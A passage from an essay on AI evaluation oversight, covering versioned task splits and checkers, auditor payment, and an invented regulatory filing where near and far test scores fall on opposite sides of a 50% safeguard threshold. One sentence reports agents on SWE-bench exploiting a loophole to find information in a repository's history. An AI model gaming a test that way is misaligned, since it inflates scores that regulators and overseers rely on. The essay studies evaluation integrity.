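Some research teams already keep parts of this record. *SkillGLoW* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through experience, used one fixed set of split files for all its runs. Each file records its name, size and random seed, and two also include a hash of the task identifiers. *Signed RL Environments* gives every task a version number and a change log, and asks that reported results include the version used. It also publishes a row for each of 76 scored runs, with every part of the reward.

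Checkers need version numbers too, because repairing a checker can change a score even if the model stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a passing score is only as valid as the tasks, the limits on exposure and the checker behind it. Full transcripts let auditors investigate problems nobody thought to record. NIST cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders later measure the effect of a loophole that allowed agents to find information in a repository's history.

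The auditor's incentives also matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor and on the alternatives. A regulator could appoint the auditor and recover the cost through a fee, so the developer can't choose the most lenient firm.

### An invented filing

Suppose a developer submits these results under a rule that requires stricter safeguards at 50%. The near test has 50 new tasks from ten task families the agent practised in fine-tuning. The far test has 50 tasks, five in each of ten environments absent from every stage of fine-tuning.

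| | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 34% | 32% |
| Tuned model | 62% | 38% |
| 95% range for the tuned model | 49% to 75% | 15% to 61% |

The near range describes the ten practised families, so it needs no correction for correlated families. The far range describes new environments in general and again uses an assumed correlation of 0.3.

The same model would pass or fail depending on the standard:

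- If the rule requires only the removal of duplicates, the developer reports 62% and the safeguards apply.
- If it requires a family split in familiar software, the filing lacks the necessary score, because the far test changed the families and the environments together.
- If it requires new environments and tools, the developer reports 38% and the safeguards don't apply, at least on the central estimate.
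- If it requires a sequestered test but doesn't specify the families, either result is possible. Hidden tasks from practised families would give a score near 62%, and hidden tasks from new environments would give one near 38%.
- If it requires paired reporting, the regulator sees both scores but still has to decide which one the threshold refers to.

The relevant figure is 62% if the threshold concerns one dangerous kind of task that the near test covers. Its range extends just below 50%, so a cautious regulator would apply the safeguards, while one who demanded firm proof would ask for more tasks. The relevant figure is 38% if the threshold concerns broad autonomy, but the test is too small to show that the model is below 50%.

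The untuned scores differ by only two points, so the gap doesn't seem to come from the far test being much harder. Fine-tuning added 28 points on the near test, which suggests the training worked, but only six on the far test. The training may have been narrow by nature, or the developer may have chosen environments that transferred badly. The auditor could help tell these explanations apart by fine-tuning another copy on a more varied mix of tasks and running it on a fresh far test. Taking the higher of the tuned and untuned scores changes nothing here, because the tuned model did better on both tests.

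To bring the near score below 50% by exclusions alone, the developer would have to discard 13 of the 31 tasks the model solved. The log and the evidence for each exclusion would make so many discarded successes easy to notice. If the developer advertised the model as completing "62% of autonomous tasks", the regulator could require it to report the 38% figure alongside, with the range for each.

The far test would need about 150 tasks in 30 new environments, or about 65 new environments with one task each, to show that a model scoring 38% has a true score below 50%. The regulator would have to decide who pays for the environments and whether the safeguards apply while they are being built.
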